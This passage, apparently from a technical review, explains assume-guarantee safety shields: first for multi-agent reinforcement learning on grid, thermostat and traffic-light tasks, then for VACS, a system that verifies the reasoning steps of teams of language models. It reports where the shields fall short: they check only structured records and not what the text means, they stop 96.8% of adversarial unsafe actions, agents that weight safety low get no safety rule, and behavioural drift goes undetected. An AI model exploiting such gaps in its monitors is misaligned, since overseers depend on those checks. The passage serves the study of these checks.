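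Kazemi and colleagues warn that because the contracts are circular, every component can fulfil its contract while the system still fails. Suppose each traffic light in a network keeps its queue short only as long as its neighbours do. If all the queues are long at the start, every light fulfils its contract and the traffic stays jammed. Their solution is induction over time, as for safety guarantees between components that react with a delay.

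They tested the method on three problems, using minimax-Q learning, a version of Q-learning for games between two opponents, and its deep-learning variant:

- Two agents on a 4 × 3 grid had to swap places without colliding. They learned an optimal pair of routes in 10 minutes.
- Sixteen rooms in a circle each had to stay between 17 and 23 degrees for 40 steps and reach a temperature between 21 and 22. Training used only three rooms and took 10 minutes.
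- Nine traffic lights each had to keep their queue at no more than 20 cars for 100 steps. Each light knew only whether a neighbour's queue was below 10, between 10 and 20, or above 20. Training took 100 minutes.

The agents in each problem were alike, so they all used one learned policy. This explains much of the speed, and a network of different agents would need a separate game for each agent.

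A shield prevents unsafe actions during training, but these agents learn by trying actions and failing, so Kazemi and colleagues assume unlimited access to a simulator. The theorem's bound also uses the exact values v₁ and v₂, which learning only approximates. To test the learned policies for the rooms and the traffic lights, they ran 1,000 simulations at each stage of training, which gives a statistical estimate of success, not a proof. However, the method needs no exact model of how the agents move, and it covers tasks such as reaching a target, which an ordinary safety shield does not ensure.

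### Contracts between language models

*VACS* applies assume-guarantee shields to teams of language models that work on a problem together. Here an agent's action is a step in a written argument. A program turns each step into a structured record with an operation, its arguments and a claim, and a verifier checks the record against formal rules. The rules require, for example, that every premise of a step has been verified and that no step contradicts an established fact.

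Each agent's contract concerns the messages it exchanges. Its assumption is that messages from the others satisfy certain conditions, written in a shared vocabulary that the verifier can check. Its guarantee is that every step it carries out obeys its own rules. The method requires three proofs:

1. Each agent can keep its guarantee if its assumption holds.
2. All the guarantees together imply all the assumptions.
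3. All the guarantees together imply that the group's conclusions are consistent.

The first two requirements are circular, so they are not enough on their own. The agents therefore work in synchronized rounds, and the proof uses induction over the rounds. The paper's guarantees do not cover agents that send messages at arbitrary times.

If a proposed step breaks a rule, the shield generates alternatives, discards those that fail the verifier and picks the best of the rest. If none remain, the agent abstains. Abstaining is always possible, so these shields never leave the agent without a permitted action. But the guarantee covers only the structured records. It does not ensure that a record captures what the text means, or that the alternatives include a correct answer.

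The rules also differ between agents. *VACS* estimates from past behaviour how much weight each agent gives to five values, including safety. Its formula includes only the rules whose weight exceeds a threshold in the agent's shield. An agent that gives little weight to safety would therefore have no safety rule in its shield, even though it is the agent that most needs one in a contract between shields.

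The table compares *VACS* with shields alone and with a majority vote, in tests on teams of four agents. The first three columns show the percentage of correct answers, and the last shows how often the results were logically inconsistent.

| Method | Mathematics | Clinical questions | Cybersecurity | Inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 90.5 | 78.0 | 64.0 | 31.7% |
| Shields only | 94.0 | 78.5 | 82.0 | 7.8% |
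| *VACS* | 95.0 | 85.4 | 90.0 | 0.0% |

Removing the shields from the full system left accuracy in mathematics at 95.0% but raised inconsistencies from 0 to 14.7%. Replacing the full system's weighted consensus method with a majority vote lowered accuracy to 90.5%. The shields therefore account for most of the system's consistency, but its accuracy comes from other parts. In separate stress tests, *VACS* rejected or replaced unsafe actions in 96.8% of adversarial cases, whereas a shield with a correct model and a complete specification would stop all of them.

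These experiments provide little evidence about agents that change. The researchers assigned each agent a role, such as rigour or efficiency, then estimated its values once and stored them. They acknowledge that a language model's behaviour can drift with its prompt and the course of a conversation. The rules already in a shield still apply after such drift, but they may no longer fit the agent, and *VACS* cannot yet detect this.
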